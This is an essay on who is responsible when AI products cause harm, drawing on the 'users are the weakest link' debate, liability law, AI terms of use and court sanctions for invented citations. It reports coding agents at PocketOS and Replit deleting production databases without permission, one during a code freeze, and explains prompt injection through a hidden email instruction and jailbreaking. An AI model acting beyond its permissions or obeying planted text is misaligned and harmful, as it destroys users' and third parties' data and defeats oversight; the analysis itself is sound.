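# AI risk and individual users: what the "weakest link" debate in cybersecurity teaches

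## What "users are the weakest link" means, and who is involved when AI causes harm

In computer security, the weakest link is the part of a system that an attacker can defeat most easily. Since about 2000, security professionals have often said that this part is the user. The idea now matters for AI as well, because companies that sell AI products commonly ask users to check the answers and, in the terms of use, to accept the consequences. If the product is an AI agent, which takes actions such as running commands or sending email, they may also ask users to approve actions in advance. Whether users ought to carry that risk depends partly on what they can actually do and partly on what people mean by "responsible."

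Priya is the only programmer at a firm that sells supplies to caterers. The firm pays for a coding agent, and she sets it to clear old test records out of a database. Before each command that changes anything, she sees an approval prompt, which asks her to allow or refuse the agent's next action. She approves thirty of these, all harmless. The thirty-first command targets the live customer database, whose name differs from the test one by three letters. She approves it too, and the command deletes the database and its backups, which were stored in the same cloud account. The firm loses its orders, and a caterer who was counting on Saturday's delivery loses a wedding contract.

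Priya is the end user, meaning she uses the AI product but neither built it nor decided to offer it. Her firm is the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to use in its workplace. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the product, though these are often two separate companies. The caterer is an injured third party who never used the agent or agreed to anything about it. No outside attacker appears in the story, though one could have planted the command. The cloud company that hosts the database also contributed to the loss, but people can easily overlook it when they argue about whether the user or the AI company is responsible.

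### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

Asking who is responsible for the lost database can mean asking who caused the loss, who could have prevented it, who deserves blame, or who should pay. These can be different people.

Lawyers commonly test for cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without the act. Priya's click, the agent's choice of command, the firm's decision to give the agent a password to live data, and the host's immediate execution of the deletion all caused the loss by that test. The test works well for ruling people out, but it doesn't help much in choosing among those who remain.

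People who did nothing that afternoon could also have helped prevent the loss. The firm could have issued a password that gave access only to test data. The developer could have made deletions look different from routine edits on the screen, and the host could have kept deleted data for a week. Priya could have read the thirty-first prompt more carefully, though in practice that means reading every prompt carefully.

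A real incident in April 2026 could have been prevented at as many points or more. A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By his account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it hit a problem with credentials. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it then used an access token meant for one limited function but carrying broad permissions. Crane also complained that Railway's setup allowed the deletion without confirmation. Railway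 has since restored the data, according to its statement to Live Science in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The maker of the agent, the maker of the model, the startup and the host therefore each had some chance to prevent or limit the loss.

Blame depends on what a person knew and what others could fairly expect of them. If Priya's prompt showed the full database name in red and was only her third of the day, she was careless. If it was her thirty-first and the name was cut off at the edge of the window, most people would forgive her, even though her click caused the same damage. Blaming the agent achieves little. Crane asked Cursor for an explanation and got a written admission that it had guessed and acted without permission, but a model can produce an apology on request and has no money to pay for the damage.

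A party may have to pay for harm even if it was not at fault. An insurer pays for losses that it did not cause and could not have prevented. An employer usually has to compensate outsiders harmed by its staff's carelessness at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. If nobody else has to pay, the loss is allocated by default to whoever suffered it.

Each step from "she clicked" to "she should have known better" to "it is her loss" needs its own reason, and loose arguments about AI often skip those reasons.

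### The legal terms for who pays

Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. The person suing has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the damage. The caterer might struggle to prove the duty, because courts in many countries hesitate to make people pay for a stranger's purely financial loss.

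Under strict product liability, if a defective product injures someone, its maker owes compensation however careful it was, so the dispute is about whether the product was defective. In much of US law, a claimant who challenges a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. Strict liability mainly covers bodily injury and damage to property, so a business that has lost its records would usually have to rely on negligence or on its contract.

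Under comparative fault, a court divides the damages by each party's share of the fault. Suppose Priya's firm sues the developer over a loss of $100,000, and the court assigns 30% of the fault to the firm because of her click. The firm then recovers $70,000. In many US states, a claimant with more than half the fault recovers nothing, so a difference of a few percentage points can determine whether the firm recovers anything.

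A disclaimer is a contract term in which a company declines to promise that its product will work. Companies usually pair it with a term that caps or excludes what they will pay if the product fails. These terms may bind Priya's firm, which accepted them when it signed up, but they do not ordinarily bind the caterer. Many legal systems also do not enforce them against consumers who have suffered bodily injury.

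### Five situations

Priya's case is only one of the ways in which AI does harm, and the end user's part varies a great deal among them.

Sometimes the user relies on a wrong answer. For example, a man asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, gets a confident but mistaken yes, and takes both. The chatbot only supplied the answer, and he took the harmful action himself. He could have checked, but the users who most need to check an answer are often the least able to, because people tend to ask about things they cannot easily judge for themselves.

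An agent may do damage with the user's approval, as in Priya's case. The PocketOS case falls just outside this description because nobody there approved the deletion. The same is true of an incident in July 2025, when the AI agent of the coding platform Replit wiped a live database during a test by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported, from Lemkin's posts, that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, meant to stop any change to live systems. Users who give an agent standing permission in advance and then leave it alone fall between Priya's case and Lemkin's, because it is not obvious that they have approved each action it goes on to take.

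An outsider may hijack the agent. Suppose Priya asks an agent to summarise her unread email, and one message contains an order, in white letters on a white background, to forward the firm's invoices to a stranger. In this attack, called prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. The British government's guidance *AI Insights: Prompt Risks* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for crafted inputs that get a model to release data or take actions it should not, and calls the planted kind indirect.

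The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is given to read as one stream, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or label which part of the text is data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), describes such measures as an overlay on a technology that doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping data and commands separate. The NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully prevented that way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. It compares the model to a "confusable deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them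 can trick into acting on their behalf. Priya would have contributed to the harm only by asking for a summary. The attacker deserves the blame, but will rarely be available to pay for the damage.

Some users set out to do harm, and some of them try jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its safety rules. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly study of security incidents, includes data from Anthropic on 793 threat actors it had taken action against for misusing its models in cyberattacks between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor had sought help with about 15 distinct attack techniques. These users are clearly to blame, but who should prevent the harm is still an open question, because Anthropic could see the activity and act on it, while the victims could not.

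Finally, AI can cause harm with no end user involved. For example, a landlord's software rejects a rental applicant because it has confused her with someone else, and no employee reviews the result. Or a developer's agent, running unattended in a test, damages a stranger's server. Advice to users can't prevent these harms, because no user is there to check an answer or refuse a prompt.

### Where the phrase comes from

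Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security consultant, opened "The Human Factor", a chapter of *Secrets and Lies* (2000), by imagining a computer system whose hardware, software and network are all secure. He wrote that the system would still have to interact with users, and that this was the biggest risk of all. "People often represent the weakest link in the security chain", he wrote, and are "chronically responsible" for the failure of security systems. The last claim is accurate if "responsible" means that people's acts are among the causes, but a reader can easily take it to mean that people are at fault.

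Kevin Mitnick brought the same message to the US Senate on 2 March 2000, six weeks after he left federal prison, where he had served time for computer and wire fraud. He specialised in social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access. In *The Testimony of an Ex-Hacker*, Mitnick (2000) told senators that companies waste the millions they spend on firewalls and encryption, because none of it addresses the weakest link. By that he meant the people who "use, administer, operate and account for" computer systems, a much larger group than end users. He described obtaining the software for a Motorola phone by making a few calls during a 15-to-20-minute walk home. Senator Joseph Lieberman asked how much hacking in general depended on such tricks. Mitnick's answer, which people who repeat the slogan seldom mention, was that most hacking exploited flaws in operating systems and applications,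 and that manufacturers ought to test their software thoroughly before release.

The phrase combines a descriptive claim, that many breaches involve a human act, with a prescriptive one, that the remedy is therefore to fix the human through training, rules or discipline, or else to blame them. Mitnick moves quickly from the first to the second in his written statement to the committee. He calls verification mechanisms "the weak link in information security", and a few lines later names user training and education as the most effective response. But his own best example suggests a different remedy. Motorola staff repeatedly read out to him, over the phone, an access code that changed every 60 seconds. The company could have trained them to refuse, but it could also have looked for a login device that gives an employee nothing to read out. In *Transforming the "Weakest Link"*, Sasse, Brostoff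 and Weirich (2001) quoted both men, agreed that more technology alone would not be enough, and objected that the label implies users are to blame. Their objection was an early statement of what became a large body of criticism.

The image of a chain also assumes that a system fails if any one part fails, so only the weakest part matters. Some security works like that, because an attacker can pick the easiest way in, but much of it works in layers, where harm follows only if every layer fails. Suppose Priya wrongly approves one destructive command in 20, and the host fails to recover deleted data one time in 50. If the two failures are independent, the firm permanently loses its data once in 1,000 destructive commands. Halving either failure rate halves the losses, even though Priya is by far the weaker layer.

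Verizon's yearly report is the usual source for the descriptive claim. For the 2026 edition, Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and found a "human element" in 62% of them, compared with 60% the year before, a difference it treats as within its margin of error. The figure covers data breaches at organisations of every kind and doesn't measure how often users of AI products make mistakes.

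Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) defines the human element broadly. It counts any breach that needed some unintentional involvement by someone in the victim organisation to progress, such as answering a call or clicking on an email. Fully automated attacks do not count. DomainTools (2025), a security company that contributes data to the report, reproduced the components for that year: abuse of credentials in 32% of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14% and interaction with malware in 7%, with some overlap. The overall percentage also depends on how Verizon classifies breaches. Verizon lowered its 2024 figure after it reclassified some ransomware cases.

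Such a count shows that a person's act was one necessary step in the breach. It leaves out the other necessary steps and how hard each would have been to remove, which we need to know to work out who was best placed to prevent the breach. For example, Verizon found that 37% of organisations in one dataset had a cloud administrator account with multifactor login switched off. Multifactor login requires a second check, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. If an employee types the password to such an account into a fake page and a thief uses it to log in, the breach has a human element. The employee could have spotted the fake page, but the organisation could also have turned on multifactor login, and the cloud company could have made it compulsory.

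The rule also misses people who build technology. When an automated attack exploits one of their mistakes and no employee has to click on anything, Verizon records no human element. Leaving aside errors and insider misuse, 31% of breaches in the 2026 edition began with a software vulnerability, now the most common way in. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited by attackers. Programmers wrote the vulnerable software, as a footnote in the 2025 edition acknowledges, and organisations left the flaws open. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Are Humans the Weakest Link in the Security Chain?*, Wendy Nather, then a strategist at the login company Duo Security, said that humans are always the weakest link, but that the humans in question may be the technology's builders and designers.

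## The case for making users responsible

There are better arguments for putting AI risk on users than the weakest-link slogan, which is a bad one. AI companies rely on some of them in their terms of use. Economists and legal philosophers developed others long before companies sold chatbots, and every week judges apply one of these to lawyers who have cited fake cases generated by a chatbot. The arguments differ in which users they cover and in whether they support a duty to take care or a duty to bear the loss.

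### What only the user knows

A developer sells the same model to a novelist and a nurse, and usually can't tell how much harm a wrong answer could do. A drug dose that is wrong by a factor of ten is harmless in a crime novel but dangerous for a real patient. The user knows how the answer will be used, and so can judge how carefully to check it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) accordingly require that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Google's terms for its coding agent go further and leave it solely to the user to decide whether an agent is fit for the job.

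This argument is convincing about the choice of task, because someone who lets an agent into her company's accounts knows better than any developer what she stands to lose. It is much less convincing about the individual mistake, because the user doesn't know how often the tool fails. The developer knows more about that, since it has tested the model and receives complaints from many customers. Priya knew that the customer database mattered but didn't know that the thirty-first command pointed at it.

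Developers also know more about how their products will be used than the argument assumes, at least when they sell a product for one profession. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare should "always verify" what it tells them and should not rely "primarily or solely" on it in decisions about a patient, which is sensible advice for a doctor. OpenAI also states in the terms that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. But a company that sells a product to hospitals under that name can hardly claim not to know what its answers will be used for.

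A second argument, based on the same variety of uses, is that nobody can make a general-purpose tool safe for all of them. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a software developer argues this about ordinary programs while complaining about bug reports that assume an attacker has already broken in. Someone can stab with a pencil, but pencils made to break on impact would also break in ordinary use. The same argument applies to a language model that can explain how locks work, since locksmiths and burglars ask much the same questions. Google takes this view in its rules for outside researchers who report flaws, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) takes its title from it.

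Few people demand a tool that is safe for every use, though, and the argument has little force against more modest demands. Nobody can make a pencil that can't be used to stab someone, but a manufacturer still shouldn't coat pencils in poisonous paint. An approval prompt that cuts off the name of the database is like the paint, because it serves no user's purpose. Invention is a harder case, because a plausible but made-up court decision is useful to a novelist writing a legal thriller and ruinous to a lawyer. But the request usually shows which of the two is asking, and a company that sells a research tool to lawyers doesn't need to accommodate novelists.

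### Deliberate misuse, and what it costs to prevent it

If a fraudster has a chatbot write letters that trick pensioners out of their savings, he is responsible for the harm in a way that the chatbot's developer is not. The classic account of this distinction is in *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argue that when someone freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits a situation that another person created, this ordinarily breaks the causal link between that other person and the harm. AI companies forbid such uses in their terms, OpenAI has pleaded misuse as a defence in court, and some legislators have proposed shielding developers on similar grounds.

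Of the six arguments, this one is the strongest on blame. It is weaker on prevention, because a deliberate wrongdoer doesn't always relieve everyone else of their duties. In 1948 an English appeal court held that a decorator had to compensate his customer for jewellery that a thief took, because the decorator had gone out and left her front door unlocked. A developer that sees a user planning a break-in and leaves the user's account open is in a similar position.

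The misuse argument also applies only to people who mean harm, so it can't justify terms as broad as OpenAI's. It doesn't cover Priya, or anyone whose agent follows a stranger's planted instruction. OpenAI makes individual users responsible for "all activities that occur under your account" and for what its agents do and share on their behalf, and it states no exception for an agent that an outsider has hijacked.

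People who oppose giving developers a duty to stop misuse usually argue that it would burden everyone else. To find and stop misuse, a company has to scan private conversations, refuse requests that are probably innocent and learn who its users are. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that people's conversations with AI deserve the same kind of protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, and that the company wanted to treat adults like adults. In the same post he announced a system to estimate users' ages, backed in some cases by identity checks, and conceded that this compromised adults' privacy. Anthropic has since added language on age and identity verification to its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*.

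A shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to balance reporting dangerous users against reporting harmless ones. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, records that OpenAI had flagged and reviewed violent chats by a user later identified as the suspect, and had banned the account. OpenAI said it did not alert the police at the time because it saw no credible and imminent threat. If a filter picked out 10,000 people who wrote about shooting someone, and one of them was going to do it, reporting them all would send the police to 9,999 people who were writing fiction, venting or asking about the news.

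That is a serious objection to making companies police their users, but it doesn't apply to most ways of preventing accidents. Nobody has to read a conversation to restrict an agent's password or keep deleted files for a week. Users who accept the risk don't get privacy in return, either. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) lets people opt out of having their conversations used to train models, but Anthropic will still train on those it flags for safety review.

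### Whether protected people take less care

Economists call it moral hazard when people who are protected from a loss do less to avoid it. If developers always reimbursed firms for deleted data, firms would have less reason to test their backups. In the 1970s, the economist Sam Peltzman made a well-known version of this argument about cars, suggesting that drivers had responded to safety rules by driving more dangerously. How much people behave this way is disputed.

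Users who expect to be compensated for their losses may take less care. This worry is strongest where a little care would prevent a lot of damage, as with backups, and weakest where users can't see the danger coming. Compensation also seldom makes up for everything, so even compensated users have an incentive to be careful. A man who asks a chatbot whether he can combine two medicines has a strong reason to want a correct answer, even if someone else would pay the hospital bill.

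Moral hazard applies to companies as well. A developer that owes a customer at most $100 for a ruinous mistake is also protected from loss, so anyone who thinks protection makes people careless should be uneasy about liability caps.

OpenAI already takes a middle course with some business customers. It offers them an indemnity, which means it promises to cover the claim if someone sues them for copyright infringement over the model's output. The promise doesn't apply if the customer knew the output was likely to infringe, or "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. Insurers do something similar when they refuse to pay for a burglary through an unlocked door. The fear of careless users is therefore a reason to attach conditions to compensation, not to deny it altogether.

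### Lawyers who file invented cases

Professionals are the best candidates for responsibility. Lawyers are trained to check authorities, owe duties to the court and to their clients, charge for their work and can lose their licences. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts.

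Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of such cases. It held 2,334 of them in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database collects decisions in which a court dealt with invented material, including some that ended in a warning, so it is not a count of punished lawyers, though people often take it as one. Most of the cases involve people who had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October and found 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 were marked as involving a professional sanction. In the lawyers' cases that involved money, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, but these figures include fee awards as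 well as penalties.

The argument from professional duty applies to the 587 cases involving lawyers, but not to the 885 involving people who represented themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford, pointed out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so it is unsurprising that people in court alone depend on cheap AI tools. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, she called it a scandal that the tools had betrayed so many of them. A court may still have to reject their filings, because a case that doesn't exist can't support a claim. But they have no legal training, and many turned to a chatbot for that reason.

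Judges have lost patience with lawyers who file AI-generated errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes one judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". Another, Judge Linda Kevins of New York, stressed that the opposing party and the court had lost time and money. This harm is a better reason to hold lawyers responsible than their own carelessness, because neither the opponent nor the court chose the tool. Some judges direct the money to those who dealt with the errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

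Judges also seem to consider what each lawyer could have done. A magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules over one brief, but fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the errors but said he had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Few AI companies make similar allowances for how much time their users had.

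Training and seniority do not guarantee that people will use AI carefully. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and whose firm had trained more than 200 employees. When told that the quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court spared the firm and ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. The penalty seems fair, since he had been given a second chance to read the cases.

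The totals offer less support for sanctions. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. That growth came after *Mata* had made headlines worldwide. Charlotin's count of cases of all kinds fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

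If he is right, developers have done more to reduce invented citations than judges have. The evidence can't clearly separate the two effects, because lawyers were learning from the sanctions while the tools improved, and decisions appear months after the filings they concern. The real decline may also be smaller than it appears. Hicks notes that an AI system can cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, which is harder to notice than an invented case.

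Legal research tools built for lawyers hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up real documents before answering, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers should check citations even at the low end of that range. This duty to the court doesn't cancel whatever the tool's seller owes the lawyer. The sanctions cases don't establish how much the seller owes, because they concern only lawyers' obligations.

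### What the companies put in their terms

AI companies ask a teenager with a homework question to check the answer, much as courts ask a lawyer to. Anthropic tells users of its consumer products not to rely on answers or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". That wording dates from October 2025 and was still posted a year later, according to the archive ConductAtlas. Taken literally, it would have the man with two medicines call a pharmacist every time, which would make asking the chatbot unnecessary. OpenAI tells users not to treat output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. Google is milder in its generative AI terms, asking users to "use discretion before relying on" output.

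In 2026 users noticed that Microsoft's terms for its assistant Copilot, quoted by ITPro, described it as "for entertainment purposes only" and told them to use it at their own risk. Microsoft then told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was meant for all uses and that the terms needed updating. The entertainment wording was probably a leftover that nobody had reviewed, but it was embarrassing because, as Office Watch observed, Microsoft was selling the same assistant as a productivity tool.

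The four companies almost unanimously hold users responsible for what AI agents do. OpenAI tells users of dots, its personal agents, that "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must also set limits, review what the agents do and monitor their own accounts for mistaken purchases. Anthropic makes users responsible for "all Actions" but warns that actions may not "operate as you intended", so users are responsible even for actions they didn't intend and Anthropic didn't promise to prevent. Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms for businesses make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising agents and for everything they do. Microsoft defines actions as tasks that Copilot carries out "on your behalf at your request", and Office Watch reports that the customer is responsible for them.

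The terms differ more over money. OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations to indemnify it, while Anthropic asks every user, including private individuals. If a freelance translator's AI agent emailed a client's confidential contract to the wrong person and the client sued Anthropic, the terms appear to let Anthropic bill the translator for its legal costs. Microsoft had a similar clause in earlier Copilot terms.

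OpenAI limits what it will pay an individual to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's limit is $100 or six months' fees. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, even if an agent destroyed work worth $100,000. xAI's limit is also $100 or the fees paid, according to Loyal Agents, a catalogue of such terms, and Terms.Law mentions $200 for Google.

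OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that these figures apply only as far as the law allows. *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (The AI Downside, 2026) explains that a business in Britain or the European Union often can't exclude liability to consumers for its own negligence, but someone still has to bring the challenge. In the United States, OpenAI sends most disputes to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, and it bars class actions. Few people will spend weeks on a claim that may be worth $240.

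### Flaws that vendors decline to count

If users are to bear the remaining risk, they can fairly expect vendors to first remove what they can. Much of that work depends on outside researchers finding and reporting flaws. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors' policies on such reports and found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for receiving them and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the vendors without a channel, some may hire testers privately, and roughly a quarter published at least a general statement about security.

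The vendors that did mention AI were selective. Ten of the 14 policies that covered prompt injection accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that covered jailbreaking did, and one of the seven that covered hallucination. Nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction, in which an outsider copies a vendor's model. Piao and colleagues suggest this is probably because extraction threatens the vendor's own intellectual property.

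Seven vendors excluded certain problems as expected behaviour of the model. Researchers who get that answer find it maddening. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a Security Boulevard article by a contributor whose company had reported flaws in several AI products, complains that vendors "almost universally told us, 'It's not our problem.'" The writer works in the security business, and the article names no vendors, so the "almost universally" is hard to check. A post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) is more specific. It accuses AI projects of "passing the buck on security" and quotes a reply from the maker of the coding agent Cursor to a user who wanted to keep the agent out of files beyond the current project. Cursor's maker replied that the agent could read files without confirmation and that this was "current behavior by design", so users had to list any files they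 wanted to keep private.

Vendors can partly justify excluding some AI flaws from their bug bounties, which pay researchers for each valid report. Google's policy says that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI excludes issues that "cannot be fixed directly". Britain's NCSC is similarly pessimistic about prompt injection. Bounties also suit faults that a programmer can reproduce and patch, and hallucinations often can't be reproduced or patched. Some companies accept such reports through another channel. Piao and colleagues count Google and Anthropic among nine vendors that actively encourage reports of AI flaws, even though they exclude particular kinds.

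But Cursor could change which files its agent opens by default, so the argument that a fix is infeasible doesn't apply there. Where a flaw has no fix, the user can't fix it either, but the vendor can at least restrict what a deceived agent can reach. No amount of care by the user would have prevented the remaining loss, so the worry about careless users is no reason to make them bear it.

### Whether accepting the terms settles the matter

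Adults may take risks, and a contract is the ordinary way to record that they have. But a user's agreement to a contract doesn't show that they weighed a risk and chose to run it, because almost nobody reads these contracts. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software companies' websites for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Courts often enforce unread terms anyway, and commerce would be slow if they didn't.

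A better defence of the terms is that limiting liability keeps prices down. Anthropic states that it would not offer its services on these terms without the limits. A company that had to insure every user against every loss would charge more or drop the free version, and many people would rather have a cheap chatbot without insurance. They can agree to that bargain in a loose sense without reading the terms, much as they know that a cheap airline ticket comes with a poor refund policy.

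For the bargain to count as a choice, though, users should have an alternative. A more expensive subscription raises the liability cap only in proportion to the fees, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's consumer terms offer a way to buy fuller cover. OpenAI does indemnify business customers against copyright claims, presumably because companies with lawyers insisted on it. Those customers' consent carries some weight, since somebody read the contract and was in a position to refuse it. Consent carries much less weight when a person clicked "accept" to get help with a letter, and the caterer who lost a wedding contract because of an agent she had never heard of didn't consent at all.

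## The case against blaming users

Most arguments for making users responsible assume that users could have been more careful without much trouble. Security researchers began testing this assumption in the late 1990s, when the usual complaint was about passwords. Employees picked weak ones, wrote them on sticky notes and lent them to colleagues, and security departments concluded that employees were careless.

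### Password rules and human memory

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, studied passwords from employees' point of view. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share may be higher.

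Employees had to remember separate passwords for different systems, and some had to change them every month. One man said he wrote his down because of the monthly changes. Others numbered theirs (name1, name2, name3), which satisfied the rule but made the passwords harder to remember, because people mix up similar items.

Both companies had also stopped issuing passwords and told employees to invent their own, but rarely explained how to invent a good one. The security departments thought the less people knew about security, the safer it was. One employee reasoned that a stranger was unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name. He was right about strangers but had not heard of cracking programs, which try every name on a list.

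The technology company gave each employee a personal password, partly so that it could tell from its logs who had done what. But employees worked in teams and shared passwords to get the work done. This gave one of them a way to avoid accountability. He used other people's passwords for certain transactions so that, if anything went wrong, "they get it in the neck, not you."

People have an obvious reason to blame the rules for their own lapses, and Adams and Sasse did not compare employees who had to follow the rules with employees who didn't. Adams and Sasse's claim to have clearly identified the cause is therefore too strong. But they also found that staff at the construction firm, where security was poor and the threats were obvious, took exemplary care of their own passwords, which is hard to explain if users are careless by nature.

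Sasse and colleagues had better evidence two years later, from the telecoms company BT, where the cost of resetting forgotten passwords was rising. BT's security staff blamed a few "repeat offenders" who asked for six or more resets a month. Six months of helpdesk logs showed that the staff were wrong, because everyone else accounted for 91.7% of the resets. Sasse and colleagues concluded that more than 90% of users could not cope, but that doesn't follow, because the figure is a share of resets, not users.

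The 144 BT employees who answered a questionnaire had 16 passwords each on average. Sasse and colleagues learned from interviews and the login records of 32 students that people hardly ever forgot a password completely. Instead, they typed one that was nearly right, out of date, or for another system. People can't forget on demand, and similar items in memory compete when they try to recall one. A login screen accepts only the exact password, so an employee with 16 of them will sometimes fail however hard she tries.

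Sasse and colleagues also describe a company whose support staff often phone employees to ask for their passwords, because many of the computers have no administrator account. A hacker who phones with the same request also gets a password, because the company's own calls have taught employees to make this mistake.

Later research supported the complaint about forced changes. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied more than 7,700 old university accounts. They found that someone who knew a user's expired password could often work out the next one, and in about 17% of accounts could do so within five guesses. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST advised organisations to require a change only when there was evidence of a breach, not at regular intervals. For years, then, security departments had blamed employees for how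 they coped with a rule that gave little protection.

### Why investigators settle on the user

*In Defence of the Human Factor* (Mc Mahon, 2020) offers an explanation for why the blame persisted, using the idea of an "acceptable" cause of an accident from the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti. Such a cause is one that an organisation can correct within its usual limits of time and money, and that fits what people expect an explanation to look like. A company can discipline an employee within days of her clicking on a bad link, whereas repairing the software that let one click infect the network might take years. Yet her job may require her to click on hundreds of links a day, and her employer had no complaint about this before the incident.

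Mc Mahon doubts that the other links in the chain are any stronger than users. He counts about 20 security updates for Apple's phone software in 2019 and asks how car owners would react if they had to repair their cars every fortnight. The comparison is a little unfair, since a phone can install an update overnight and frequent updates may mean that the maker is diligent. He also cites a more troubling survey of 118 senior European security professionals, in which only 29% agreed that organisations discipline users' errors fairly and openly regardless of seniority. The survey is small, but if punishment depends on rank, being punished is not good evidence that someone was careless.

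The WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world and demanded payment, shows how readily people blame users. *Is the Responsibilization of the Cyber Security Risk Reasonable and Judicious?* (Renaud, Flowerday and colleagues, 2018) traces the news coverage. Some of the first reports wrongly blamed a user who had fallen for a fake email, but the software spread between unprotected computers without anyone clicking on anything. Journalists then blamed Microsoft, Britain's National Health Service for not installing Microsoft's fix, the British government for underfunding the health service, the American and British intelligence agencies, and finally North Korea.

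### Advice in place of protection

Renaud and colleagues use the term responsibilization for a policy in which a government tells individuals what precautions to take against a risk, then leaves them to accept the blame and the consequences if they come to harm. They argue that most governments treat cybersecurity this way, and they ask whether this is reasonable, given what people know, and judicious, given who gets hurt.

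Renaud and colleagues compare cybersecurity with older risks. Governments mostly leave smoking to the individual, except where the smoke reaches other people. Householders were once responsible for dealing with fires too, but firefighting takes special skill and fire spreads to the neighbours, so governments set up fire brigades and building codes. Governments came to manage infectious disease and driving in a similar way. Renaud and colleagues conclude that advice alone is a poor policy when managing a risk requires expertise and one person's failure harms many others, and that cybersecurity meets both conditions. In *Cyber Security Responsibilization*, which covers China and the Five Eyes countries, Renaud, Orgeron and colleagues add that citizens seldom have expert training or funding and may not know they are at risk.

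The test works well for AI because it distinguishes between uses. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a film needs no expertise, and a bad recommendation harms nobody else. But if he gives an agent access to his email, he would need unusual knowledge to spot a planted instruction, and a mistake could expose everyone who has written to him.

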